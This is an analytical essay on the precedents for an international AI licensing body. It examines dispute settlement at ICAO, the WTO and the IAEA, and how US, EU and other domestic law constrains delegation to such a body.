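The ICAO Council adopts annexes to the Chicago Convention, ICAO's founding treaty. Under Article 84, it also decides disputes between members about the treaty or its annexes that they cannot settle by negotiation. States that are party to a dispute do not vote on it. The assembly of all members must suspend the voting rights of a state in default, and members must close their airspace to an airline that defies a final decision. But an appeal suspends most of the council's decisions until the appeal is decided.

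For about 80 years the council avoided a final judgment in any dispute. Either the parties settled or the case stalled on preliminary questions. One such dispute began in June 2017, when Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates cut diplomatic ties with Qatar and barred Qatari aircraft from their airports and airspace. Qatar complained to the council that October.

The four states replied that the real dispute was about much more than aviation. They said they were lawfully responding to Qatar's breach of other agreements, which a council of aviation delegates had no authority to judge. They also said that Qatar had not tried to negotiate. The council rejected these objections in June 2018 by 23 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions, and the four states appealed to the ICJ.

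The ICJ unanimously rejected the appeal in July 2020. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 14 July 2020* (2020), a dispute about aviation rules still counts as one when it is part of a larger dispute. A state cannot remove a case from the council by raising a defence that involves other treaties, and the council may consider those treaties as far as it needs to. The court also found that Qatar had satisfied the duty to negotiate by raising the restrictions inside ICAO, where talks were making no progress.

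The four states had also argued that the case would damage the council's integrity as a judge. The ICJ found this idea hard to apply to a body whose members represent governments. It said that the power to settle disputes does not make the council "a judicial institution in the proper sense of that term".

The ICJ also dismissed a complaint that the council's procedure had been unfair, because the questions were purely legal and the court could check the council's answers itself. It hinted that the council should give reasons for future decisions. Qatar and its neighbours settled their dispute in January 2021, and the council never had to rule on the restrictions themselves.

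The council gave its first full judgment in a much harder case. On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands brought a claim against Russia in March 2022 under the rule that states must not use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Коммерсантъ's *МИД России* reports that Russia took part at first but withdrew in 2024 because it considered most of the council biased. In May 2025 the Dutch government announced that the council had found Russia responsible.

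Russia says it will never recognise the decision, and it has also appealed to the ICJ. It lodged the appeal in September 2025 and filed its written case on 29 June 2026, according to TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*. Its foreign ministry complains that the council relied on a Dutch-led investigation without conducting its own, and that the council exceeded its powers by telling Russia to negotiate reparations with the two governments.

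The Netherlands and Australia will reply next, and hearings will follow, according to РИА Новости's *Россия будет добиваться отмены решения совета ИКАО по MH17* (2026). ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026) reports that the case was still pending in early November.

Russia's foreign ministry also points out, correctly, that the council members represent governments and are not judges. The ICJ said much the same in 2020 but did not treat it as a reason to stop the council from deciding. The complaint about procedure may be stronger this time. In the Qatar case, the ICJ could excuse a rough procedure because nobody needed to establish any facts. The MH17 case depends on who brought a missile launcher into a field in Ukraine and who fired it. If the council took the answer from one side's investigators, the ICJ will have to decide how much of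 the evidence to re-examine.

However, in July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights, whose judges are independent, also held Russia responsible for the attack, so the council's make-up probably did not change the result. It did give Russia an easy way to discredit the result, and the politics around the council have made this problem worse. Russia failed to win a seat in 2022 and again in 2025. УНН's *Россия после двух провалов даже не решилась баллотироваться в Совет ИКАО* (2026) reports that Russia did not stand in November 2026, and that Ukraine's foreign ministry calls this a success in isolating Moscow.

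Drafters can keep a political council as the first judge if a court hears appeals, since the right to appeal has so far kept even Russia in the dispute procedure. But the council should have an independent panel to establish the facts. This would matter for AI, where disputes would often be about what a firm ran on its chips and when.

### A court without judges

The WTO's members built the most court-like of these four institutions. A panel, usually of three people, hears a trade dispute first. Either side could then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, whose members served four-year terms and could not work for a government. The losing state could not veto the result, because a ruling took effect unless every WTO member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. If the loser did not comply, the winner could ask for permission to impose trade sanctions of about equal value.

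The treaty also barred the judges from adding to or diminishing the members' rights and obligations, and the United States accuses them of doing so. Some of its objections to foreign tribunals are constitutional, but at the WTO it mainly argues that the judges made law. WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that American diplomats had identified 56 examples of this from 2000 to 2019.

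The best-known quarrel is over a calculation called zeroing. A government may put an extra duty on imports that a foreign firm "dumps", meaning it sells them abroad for less than at home. Suppose a firm charges $100 at home and exports two units, one for $90 and one for $110. The average export price is $100, so on average there is no dumping. Under zeroing, the government counts the first sale as $10 of dumping and the second as zero instead of minus $10. It finds $10 of dumping on $200 of exports and can charge a duty of 5%.

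The Appellate Body ruled against zeroing in a European case in 2001 and then repeatedly in American ones. It reasoned that the WTO's anti-dumping agreement requires a "fair comparison" for the product as a whole, so an authority cannot ignore the sales that were not dumped. The United States replied that the agreement never mentions zeroing and that the negotiators had failed to agree on a ban. The agreement also requires judges to accept a national authority's interpretation when the text permits more than one. The United States largely gave up the practice in 2012 but continued to object to the rulings.

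Both readings of the text are reasonable, so counting examples cannot settle the dispute. In the judges' defence, the text left a gap, and somebody had to decide what "fair comparison" meant. The same body also ruled for the United States in many of the cases that the United States brought. WTO members can overrule an interpretation by a three-fourths vote, but they have never done so.

That last point is weaker than it looks, since WTO members decide by consensus in practice. A parliament can change a statute if it dislikes a court's interpretation, but at the WTO a single member that is satisfied with a ruling can block such a change, so the ruling is more or less permanent. The Americans were right that this gave the judges a lot of power, whether or not they misused it.

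Appointments to the Appellate Body need consensus, so the United States could block them alone. In 2016 the Obama administration blocked a second term for a South Korean member, Seung Wha Chang, because it disliked rulings he had taken part in. The Trump administration then blocked every appointment from 2017. Members left as their terms ended, and after 10 December 2019 only one remained, too few to hear a case, which requires three.

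A state that loses before a World Trade Organization panel can now keep the ruling from taking legal effect by appealing, because there is no working appeals body to hear the case. Indonesia did this in 2022 after losing a case about its ban on nickel ore exports, and the United States did it in 2023 over its steel tariffs. There were four such appeals in the year to September 2026, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). An official told the newspaper that many other losing states had chosen not to appeal so that the rulings could go ahead.

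Some members, but not the United States, have joined a substitute arrangement, promising each other to send appeals to arbitrators. By March 2026 it had 61 members and had decided two appeals, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. States had also started 22 new disputes in two years. In the same period they accepted five panel reports without an appeal and settled eight other disputes themselves. States therefore still use the dispute system, but the blockade has made compliance optional for any loser outside the substitute arrangement.

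In November 2026 Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the seats, and the United States refused again. At the same meeting Brazil asked for a panel on new American duties of 25% and 12.5%. The United States blocked the request, as any defendant can do once. If Brazil asks again, it will get its panel. But if the United States loses, it can appeal, and nobody can hear the appeal while the seats are empty.

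WTO members are discussing whether to make panel reports final, which would close the gap by eliminating appeals. The WTO's General Council met in October but made no decision on reform, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

The support of 132 members shows that most of the states bound by the rulings, including some that lost expensive cases, prefer them to having no appeal, though it does not prove that the rulings were correct. The flaw was that a single WTO member could still veto the appointment of judges, even though it could no longer veto their judgments. An AI treaty could let judges stay in office until they are replaced, or allow appointments by a large majority. Either rule would stop one state from closing the court, but would not remove its reasons for wanting to. With such rules at the WTO, the United States might have left the organization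 or ignored the rulings. A way to overrule a judgment without unanimity would address the complaint more directly.

### Iran and the nuclear inspectors

Under IAEA safeguards, separate bodies establish the facts, judge them and decide on punishment. Inspectors report to the director general, who reports to a board of 35 states. The board votes on whether a state has failed to comply with its safeguards agreement, which requires the state to declare its nuclear material and let inspectors check it. The board can then refer the state to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a response. Iran's agreement provides for arbitration of disputes, except those over a board finding that the agency cannot verify Iran's material.

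On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. The resolution was based on Iran's failure since 2019 to explain traces of nuclear material at several undeclared sites. The board had last found Iran in non-compliance in 2005. It put off a referral to the Security Council to leave room for diplomacy.

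Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed the main nuclear sites on 22 June. On 25 June the Iranian parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the agency. A government spokesman quoted in ABNA's *Grossi* said that under that law, Iran decides on each inspection request in coordination with its Supreme National Security Council. The last inspectors left in early July.

Iranian officials blamed both the finding and the attacks, so their effects cannot be separated by the order of events alone. But there is some evidence from the single day between them, when the finding had not yet ended inspections. Iran responded to the finding by declaring a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June but could not go because of the attacks, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

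Earlier cases that didn't involve bombing are better evidence of what a finding does by itself. When the board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, Iran stopped applying stricter inspection rules that it had accepted voluntarily. When the board criticised Iran in June 2022, Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras. In both cases Iran withdrew cooperation that it considered optional and let routine inspections continue. Without the war, the June 2025 finding would probably have led to a similar loss of cooperation.

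The pattern of access after the attacks also suggests that they were the main reason Iran restricted inspections. By November 2025 inspectors had returned to several sites that had not been attacked, according to Qazinform's *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran*, but not to the bombed ones. If Iran had mainly wanted to punish the board, it would have had little reason to treat the two groups of sites differently. But the bombed sites are also where Iran kept its most highly enriched uranium, so it may have kept inspectors out to hide that uranium.

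The board's later decisions make this less clear. In September 2025, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume. In November the board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over. A demand from the board could evidently still reduce the agency's access, or at least give Iran an excuse to refuse it.

American and Israeli strikes began a new war on 28 February 2026 and hit nuclear sites again. In September the board finally referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance. Inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station that month, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In mid-November the agency proposed that Iran restore access gradually.

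Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, refused two days after news of the proposal came out. He said inspectors would stay out of the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions were met, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). He also suspected that the agency's request was meant to show how well the American weapons had worked. His stated reasons concern the war, not the finding, but governments do not always give their real reasons.

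The agency last estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kilograms, as of 13 June 2025. It estimates that this could be enough for up to ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further. It no longer knows where the uranium is or how much remains. As Libnanews points out, a failure to verify is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything. But a board has little new evidence to judge when the material cannot be inspected, and an AI inspectorate denied access to a data centre would have the same problem.

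Iran has also faced a penalty that did not depend on the board. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, any participant could complain of a serious breach, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could block that vote but could not stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China call them invalid. The sanctions have not led Iran to let inspectors back into the bombed sites.

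## Checking the grant against the US Constitution

A body that refuses licences or finds violations also needs legal authority inside each member state. In the United States, much depends on whether its decisions would bind Americans directly or only bind the US government under international law. McGinnis (2009) argues in *Medellín and the Future of International Delegation* that only decisions that bind Americans directly raise serious constitutional questions. For other decisions, Congress or the President must act before anyone's legal rights change, so voters know whom to hold responsible. Edward Swaine objects that an international obligation can affect what the United States does even if no court enforces it. McGinnis replies that many things foreign governments do can also affect what the United States does.

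If a treaty does give a body's decisions direct effect, a US lawyer would apply four tests to it.

| Test | Strongest objection | Strongest reply |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmaking | Congress would give its power to a body that neither it nor the President controls | Congress may leave details to others if it gives them a guiding principle |
| Appointments | Officials whom no President chose would exercise power over Americans | They hold office under international law, not US law |
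| Judging | No federal court could correct the body's legal mistakes | The United States has set up such tribunals by treaty since 1794 |
| Searches and property | Foreign inspectors could enter without a warrant and see trade secrets | Congress can require a warrant and compensate firms for losses |

### Lawmaking

The Constitution gives "all legislative Powers" to Congress. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not hand those powers to anyone else. But Congress cannot settle every detail of modern government, so in 1928 the Supreme Court said that Congress may leave some decisions to others if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide them.

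This test is easy to pass. The Court has struck down statutes for failing it only twice, both times in 1935, according to *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a commentary in the Harvard Law Review. The Court has upheld laws that told agencies to regulate in the "public interest, convenience, or necessity" or to set "just and reasonable" rates.

In 2019 four justices signalled that they wanted a stricter test, but in June 2025 the Court declined to adopt one. The case concerned a fund for subsidising phone and internet services, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) finances by charging telecoms companies and a private company helps to run. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC's Universal Service Fund* (2025) reports that the Court upheld both arrangements by six votes to three and found "no impermissible transfer of authority".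 The private company's role was lawful because the FCC kept ultimate authority over it, according to Supreme Court Case Tracker's *Federal Communications Commission, et al., Petitioners v. Consumers' Research, et al*.

Notice & Comment, a blog on regulation, argues that the Court is losing interest in reviving the doctrine because it has found other ways to restrain agencies. Judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. They also expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance.

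A statute that let a council adjust a computing threshold for a stated safety purpose would easily pass the ordinary test. The best objection is that the cases upholding broad grants mostly involve agencies inside the US government. In 1936 the Court struck down a grant of power to private individuals in the coal industry. The FCC ruling also supports the objection, since it allowed an outsider to assist a federal agency but not to make the final decision. An international council that made the final decision on the threshold could not rely on that ruling.

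### A pesticide and the ozone treaty

The closest precedent for an international rule-making body is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to government agencies. The case concerned methyl bromide, an ozone-destroying gas that farmers inject into the soil to kill pests before planting.

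In 1997 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed that developed countries would stop producing and consuming methyl bromide by 2005, except "to the extent that the Parties decide to permit" it for critical uses. The US Clean Air Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grant exemptions "to the extent consistent with" the protocol.

The parties set the terms of these exemptions in two decisions. In 1997 they agreed that a country could allow new production only if it had taken all feasible steps to reduce its need and could not meet that need from existing stocks. In March 2004 they approved 8,942 tonnes of critical uses in the United States for the following year, of which 7,659 tonnes could come from new production and 1,283 from stocks. They added that each country should apply the 1997 conditions and take its stocks into account.

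The EPA then allowed the full 7,659 tonnes of new production without deducting the rest of the stocks, which seem to have been at least as large as the year's allocation. It also let users without an exemption buy from the stocks. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. Its expert estimated that the year's new production would cause more than 10 deaths and more than 2,000 cases of nonfatal skin cancer.

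The court held that the parties' decisions were not law, so it ruled against NRDC without deciding whether the EPA had followed them. The protocol had no provision stating that the decisions would bind domestic courts. The decisions filled a gap that the protocol had left for later, rather than interpreting an unclear term in it, which made the protocol an "agreement to agree" on this point. The judges compared it to a treaty to save fuel whose members later vote for a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, and said that nobody would think the vote had changed American law.

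The court also wanted to avoid a constitutional problem. If the decisions were law, Congress had either delegated lawmaking to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the Senate's consent. American judges avoid reading a statute in a way that raises constitutional doubts when another reading is plausible. So the court treated the decisions as political commitments, which governments enforce by negotiation. It noted that the other parties had met again after the EPA issued its rule and had not complained.

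A week after the ruling, Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a blog post on international law, questioned whether such decisions are only political commitments. The fullest criticism of the ruling comes from *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation*, an unsigned note in the Harvard Law Review (2012). It argues that the protocol clearly gave the parties power over exemptions and that Congress clearly told the EPA to follow the protocol. The United States could also have blocked the decisions, since the parties acted by consensus.

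This is a fair criticism of how the court read the statute, but the court could have relied instead on a weakness in NRDC's argument. The 2004 decision said only that each country "should" apply the conditions, and the EPA regarded that part as advice.

The ruling leaves several questions open:

- The court raised the constitutional problem but did not resolve it. A case note, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2017), calls its remarks dicta, meaning comments that do not bind later courts.
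- The Clean Air Act defines the protocol to include later "adjustments" by the parties. Both sides agreed that the two decisions were not adjustments, so the court did not say whether an adjustment would bind the EPA. For methyl bromide itself, Congress was more cautious and tied the EPA to the schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998.
- Judge Harry Edwards, who agreed with the result, stressed that the case did not involve a tribunal whose judgments the United States had promised to accept.
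- The EPA stayed within the total that the parties had approved. If it had allowed 10,000 tonnes, NRDC could have relied on the protocol's own ban rather than on the decisions.

The last question matters most for licensing. Suppose Congress bans large AI training runs unless an international body has issued a licence. If the body refuses a firm a licence, the firm is still subject to Congress's own ban, so no court has to enforce the refusal as law. An opponent would reply that Congress had still given outsiders the power to decide who may act. McGinnis similarly argues that a law is unconstitutional if it lets the President rescue companies only when the heads of certain banks agree.

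### Appointments

Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the President chooses senior federal officers and the Senate confirms them. The Supreme Court applies the clause to anyone who exercises substantial government authority. Yoo argues in *The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution* (1998) that the clause is a serious obstacle for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The convention's inspectors work for the OPCW, whose staff choose the sites for routine visits. Inspectors may question employees, take samples and photographs, and read documents. An office of Congress estimated that about 10,000 American sites could qualify for inspection, and a challenge inspection can reach any location in the country. Yoo thinks that people who search American property exercise public authority, and that Americans cannot hold these inspectors or whoever appointed them to account.

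The usual reply is that the clause covers only offices under US law, while inspectors hold theirs under international law. McGinnis finds this incomplete because it does not explain how someone acting only under international law can change an American's rights at home. He finds a better answer in the treaty power. In the Jay Treaty of 1794, the United States and Britain set up joint commissions, one of which ruled on debts that Americans owed to loyalists. The Senate had not approved most of that commission's members. Opponents called the arrangement unconstitutional, and Alexander Hamilton replied that the treaty power covered every kind of agreement usual among nations.

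Later history helps the defenders less. Some American politicians in the nineteenth century doubted that the Constitution allowed the country to join Britain in courts to try slave traders. McGinnis gives these doubts little weight because they came too late to show what the framers meant. But as Yoo concedes, by 1998 the Supreme Court had never held a treaty provision unconstitutional, so a challenger would be asking the Court to do something new.

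The defence is stronger for inspectors than for licensing officials, because an inspector gathers facts for someone else to act on, while a licensing official can decide whether an American firm may operate. Drafters could hardly solve this by having the Senate confirm the official, because every other member might then want its own legislature to do the same.

### Judging

Article III of the Constitution gives judicial power to federal courts, whose judges serve for life. Congress may let other tribunals decide some matters, including money claims against the government. But even on a flexible view of Article III, a federal court must usually make the final decision on whether such a tribunal acted lawfully. This requirement conflicts with a main reason states create international tribunals, which is to prevent any single country's judges from making the final decision.

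The best American example of the problem is the binational trade panels in the 1988 free-trade agreement with Canada, which a later agreement extended to Mexico. When an American company complains that a Canadian rival is dumping goods, US agencies decide whether to add a duty. Either side can then ask a panel with members from both countries, instead of a federal court, to review the decision. The panel applies US law, and its ruling binds the agencies.

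In 1988 McGinnis, then a Justice Department official, testified for the department before a Senate committee that giving these panels direct effect would violate the Appointments Clause. Congress approved the panels anyway, but provided that if the courts struck down direct effect, the President could accept panel decisions on behalf of the United States. The courts have never settled whether the panels are constitutional.

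The panels' defenders can argue that import duties are a matter between a company and the government, and that Congress has more freedom to keep such matters out of Article III courts than disputes between private parties. A licence to train an AI model would probably also count as a matter between a company and the government. McGinnis still doubts that the panels are valid, because Congress approved them by ordinary majorities and not as a treaty.

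The Supreme Court came close to addressing the issue in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The authorities had not told José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas, that he could contact his consulate. In 2004 the ICJ ruled that he and 50 other Mexicans were entitled to have their convictions reconsidered, even if they had raised the point too late under state rules. Texas refused, and President George W. Bush then instructed state courts to follow the ruling.

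The Court sided with Texas. The United States had accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction, and under the UN Charter each member "undertakes to comply" with the ICJ's decisions. The majority read this as a promise by governments to act, not as an order to their judges. One reason was that the Charter's remedy for noncompliance is to go to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. The Court also held that the President could not make the ruling binding by himself. Texas executed Medellín that August.

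The majority wanted a clear statement that the ICJ's judgments would have domestic effect. The three dissenters replied that one can hardly expect such a statement in a treaty among many states, because each state has its own rules on domestic effect. McGinnis thinks the majority applied a stricter test than it usually applies to treaties because an international court, rather than the treaty itself, had laid down the rule.

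The justices seemed to assume that Congress could supply the missing statement, although Antonin Scalia had wondered at the hearing whether the President and the Senate could take away the Court's own power to interpret treaties. A drafter can satisfy *Medellín* with one plain sentence in the treaty or the statute, but that sentence would expose the grant to the Article III challenge the Court did not have to decide.

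### Searches and property

The Fourth Amendment protects Americans from unreasonable searches, and the Fifth requires the government to pay for property it takes. The Supreme Court has held that treaties must comply with the Bill of Rights, so a drafter cannot use a treaty to avoid either requirement.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a challenge inspection may take account of its constitutional rules on searches and property when it gives access, but it may not use those rules to hide a violation. Yoo found it unclear how this provision would work in practice.

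In 1997 a House bill provided for warrants in challenge inspections but not in routine ones. The Senate passed a bill that required the government to ask for the owner's consent and, if the owner refused, to obtain an administrative warrant, which a judge can issue for a regulatory inspection without evidence of a crime. The act Congress passed in 1998 takes the Senate bill's approach to routine inspections. For a challenge inspection without consent, the government must show probable cause and obtain a criminal search warrant. If a rival country's suspicion doesn't amount to probable cause, a judge would have to refuse the warrant, and the United States might then break the treaty.

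To protect trade secrets, the House bill withheld some confidential business information from inspectors, while the Senate bill appeared to make inspectors liable for illegal disclosures. The 1998 act lets firms sue the US government for losses that inspectors cause, and the government can try to recover the money from those responsible. The President may also refuse an inspection on national security grounds, which is hard to reconcile with the treaty. The Senate added a condition that no samples may leave the country for analysis.

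A similar law for AI would have to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They may be a firm's most valuable secret, and they are easy to copy. Compensation would not recover the copies, so the law would have to limit what inspectors can see or take away.

### Special suspicion or ordinary treatment

Much of this law is unsettled, so it matters how suspicious judges should be of a delegation. McGinnis thinks international delegations deserve more suspicion than domestic ones. The President appoints the head of a domestic agency and can often dismiss them. Congress holds hearings and controls the budget, and courts can review what the agency does. All these controls are weaker or missing for an international body. He also expects people who choose international careers to favour giving international bodies more power.

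Congress can pass a law to end American participation, but it cannot rewrite the body's rules without persuading the other members. McGinnis compares this to a President who may abolish the whole Clean Air Act but may not dismiss the head of the EPA. Abolishing the Act would be so extreme that the agency's head could mostly ignore the threat.

He would therefore allow direct effect only through a treaty, which needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and only if the treaty says so clearly. Congress could not add direct effect later by ordinary statute. The extra votes required at the start would make up for weak control afterwards. Other countries would also have a reason to improve the body to win those votes, for example by adding a council that could overrule its officials.

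*International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* accepts some of these concerns but denies that they justify a stricter nondelegation test. It points out that a body that wants to keep the United States as a member has to consider American wishes. If Congress expects the body to drift from those wishes, Congress can demand safeguards or refuse to join. The paper does not address the appointments and Article III objections.

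The two sides also disagree about voters. In a survey that McGinnis used in earlier work, 58% of Americans knew that the Supreme Court decides whether laws are constitutional, but only 35% claimed to have heard of the International Criminal Court. He concludes that voters cannot easily monitor international bodies. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* suggests that people may just care less about these bodies, and that voters don't need to know how a body works to punish the politicians who gave it power. It also argues that a higher hurdle would block good agreements along with bad ones and weaken American negotiators.

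The argument that the United States keeps control works well for a body in which it has a veto, but badly for one in which other members can outvote it. The 2012 note acknowledges that keeping control is in tension with one reason states delegate, which is to limit their own choices. A licensing body whose refusals must bind even its most powerful members would be more like the body McGinnis describes.

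But this does not mean judges should decide which delegations are worthwhile. McGinnis himself says they are poorly placed to do so, which is why he prefers a voting rule. He estimated that winning two-thirds of the Senate would be appreciably but not hugely harder than passing ordinary legislation. The Senate's resistance to the law of the sea convention suggests he was too optimistic.

Neither view is settled law, but McGinnis's better predicts what courts will do. In both the methyl bromide case and *Medellín*, the judges demanded more of an international decision than they normally would of a domestic one.

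### A domestic agency in between

The usual solution is to give the international decision no direct effect and have a domestic agency adopt it. Congress could also enact each decision itself, which McGinnis considers unproblematic because Congress would take full responsibility, but it could hardly pass a statute for every licence. An agency can act faster under a statute that contains a guiding principle. The President appoints the agency's head, and firms can challenge its decisions in federal court.

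The FCC ruling suggests that an outside organisation may do much of the work if the agency keeps the final say. If the agency has to adopt whatever the international body decides, a court may conclude that the body is still exercising the power. A real right to refuse makes the arrangement safer in court but gives other countries less reason to trust the American commitment.

Adopting an international decision through a domestic rule can be slow, as methyl bromide shows. The EPA invited applications for exemptions in May 2002, more than two and a half years before the exemptions would start. The parties agreed on the amounts in March 2004. The EPA proposed a rule in August and issued it in late December, about a week before the ban began. It took nine months to adopt a decision that the United States itself had requested. NRDC's lawsuit then lasted until August 2006, long after the 2005 growing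 season.

Congress could set a shorter deadline, and American law already exempts some foreign affairs rules from the usual public comment period. Congress could also let an international decision take effect unless the agency objects within, say, 30 days. This would be quicker, but it would bring back the lawmaking objection, because an outside body's decision would become US law if the agency did nothing.

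Relying on an American agency to put the international decision into effect also makes the result less certain. The agency may depart from the decision, as NRDC accused the EPA of doing, and an American court may decline to correct it. A court may also strike down the agency's rule for reasons unrelated to the treaty. An agency that adopted a sharp cut in a computing threshold would need a statute that clearly allowed it, because judges no longer defer to agencies on unclear wording.

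Other governments can protect themselves by agreeing on penalties in advance. WTO rulings have no direct effect in US law, but the trade sanctions used to enforce them hurt American exporters, who then press their government to comply. McGinnis doubts this would work outside trade. Exporters accept the risk because trade agreements open foreign markets to them, and they would probably oppose a treaty that used sanctions on their goods to enforce something else.

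Refusing a licence would be especially awkward. The applicant could ask a federal court to review the refusal, and the court would normally expect the agency to give its own reasons and evidence, not just report that an international body had said no. If the evidence came from a confidential inspection in another country, the agency might be unable to produce it.

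## Checking the grant against European and Chinese law

American judges rarely strike down a delegation for giving too little guidance. EU judges look more closely at how much policy a technical body can make and whether a court can review its decisions. In France and Germany, a treaty that transfers powers may need a constitutional amendment or a supermajority. Chinese courts cannot strike down a treaty, so the government's view of sovereignty matters most there.

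### From scrap metal to short selling

The EU's main rule on delegation comes from a 1958 case about a levy on steelmakers. The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let two bodies set up under Belgian private law run a scheme that used the levy to subsidise imported scrap. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged the demand for payment, and the Court of Justice annulled the demand.

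Under the Meroni judgment, an institution may delegate "clearly defined executive powers", because a court can check their use against objective criteria, but not discretion so wide that the recipient makes economic policy, because the founding treaty gave those choices to someone else. Lawyers now call this distinction the Meroni doctrine, and Patrin (2021) lists the passage containing it among the judgment's key paragraphs. In Romano (1981), the Court added that an administrative commission on migrant workers' social security could not adopt acts with the force of law.

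After the 2008 financial crisis, EU governments wanted an agency with more power, so they created the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). In 2012 they let it restrict short selling, which means selling shares one does not own in the hope that the price will fall. The United Kingdom asked the Court of Justice to annul this power because it gave ESMA a great deal of political discretion. European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU* (2014) suggests that the British government may have cared more about its financial industry than about the constitutional balance.

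The Court's adviser, Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen, also recommended annulment, but on another ground. He thought the power went beyond harmonising national laws, which was the purpose of the treaty article it was based on (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Council & Parliament*, 2013). The Court rejected both arguments and upheld the power in January 2014.

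### Rewriting one clause

Suppose an AI treaty says that a council "may lower the training threshold whenever it considers this necessary for safety". The training threshold is the amount of computation above which a developer needs a licence, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. An EU judge applying Meroni would probably object, because the council chooses both the reason for acting and the new threshold.

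The Court of Justice of the European Union's press summary, *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014), lists the limits that satisfied the judges. A drafter could adapt each of them.

| Limit on ESMA | Matching words for the training threshold |
|---|---|
| A threat to financial markets or financial stability, with effects across borders | Published tests show that models below the threshold have a dangerous ability listed in an annex, and developers in at least two states could train them |
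| National authorities have not acted, or their measures have not worked | The states concerned have not restricted this training, or their restrictions have failed |
| ESMA must consider how far the measure addresses the threat or helps authorities monitor it, and avoid regulatory arbitrage and disproportionate harm to markets | The council must consider how far the cut reduces the danger, whether developers would move elsewhere, and the cost to harmless research |
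| ESMA must consult the European Systemic Risk Board and notify national authorities | The council must consult a scientific panel and notify national regulators |
| ESMA must review the measure at least every three months | The council must review the cut on a fixed date |
| The Commission can specify the criteria further | The conference of member states can specify the criteria further |
| A court can review the measure | The council must publish its reasons, and an affected developer can go to court |

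The Court said it was applying Meroni, but in practice it relaxed the doctrine. ESMA still has to judge whether falling share prices threaten the financial system and whether a ban would do more harm than good, and those judgments are partly policy choices. The Court accepted them because ESMA has specialist knowledge and has to act within these limits.

The EU Court of Justice also held that EU agencies may adopt measures of general application, which Romano had seemed to rule out. By 2014 the EU's treaties expressly allowed courts to review agencies' acts. In European Law Blog's view, this had weakened one of the original reasons for being strict about delegation.

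ESMA has used the power cautiously. In March 2020, as markets fell at the start of the pandemic, it lowered the threshold at which investors had to report short positions to regulators from 0.2% of a company's shares to 0.1%. It renewed the measure three times and let it lapse after a year. National regulators, not ESMA, imposed the bans on short selling in spring 2020.

A three-month review period suits a market panic better than a training threshold. A large training run can take months, so a developer might wait for a lowered threshold to expire. The Court treated the short review period as one limit among several and did not say every delegation needs it. A drafter could therefore allow a longer period and compensate by limiting the council to a numerical range for the threshold, such as 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

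### When the body is outside the Union

Meroni and the short-selling ruling concern delegation within the EU's own legal system, so they apply to a global AI body only by analogy. The Court of Justice (1977) considered a closer case in its opinion on a planned fund for barges on the Rhine, the Moselle and connected waterways. Because there were too many barges, the fund would have used contributions from all the vessels to pay owners to take some out of service for a while. Switzerland would also have belonged to the fund, whose general decisions would have applied directly in every member state, without national legislation.

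The Court accepted the fund's decision-making powers, which it called "only executive". The founding text fixed the first year's contribution rate, and the board could change it later only within set limits or by a unanimous vote. This supports limiting changes to the training threshold to a numerical range. But the Court did not decide whether the EU (then the European Economic Community) could give an outside body more discretion.

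The Court rejected the fund because of who would run it. The member states would cast the votes, while the European Commission would chair the board without voting. Ireland had chosen not to take part. Most decisions would need the support of at least three of five named states: Belgium, France, West Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland. The Court concluded that the agreement would change the relationship between member states. The judges were more critical because the Commission had suggested that the fund might serve as a model for later agreements.

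Special votes could cause the same problem in an AI treaty. Negotiators might want to give the Netherlands one, because the Dutch firm ASML makes machines that chipmakers need to produce the most advanced chips. If the EU joined the treaty, that vote could conflict with the equality of EU member states.

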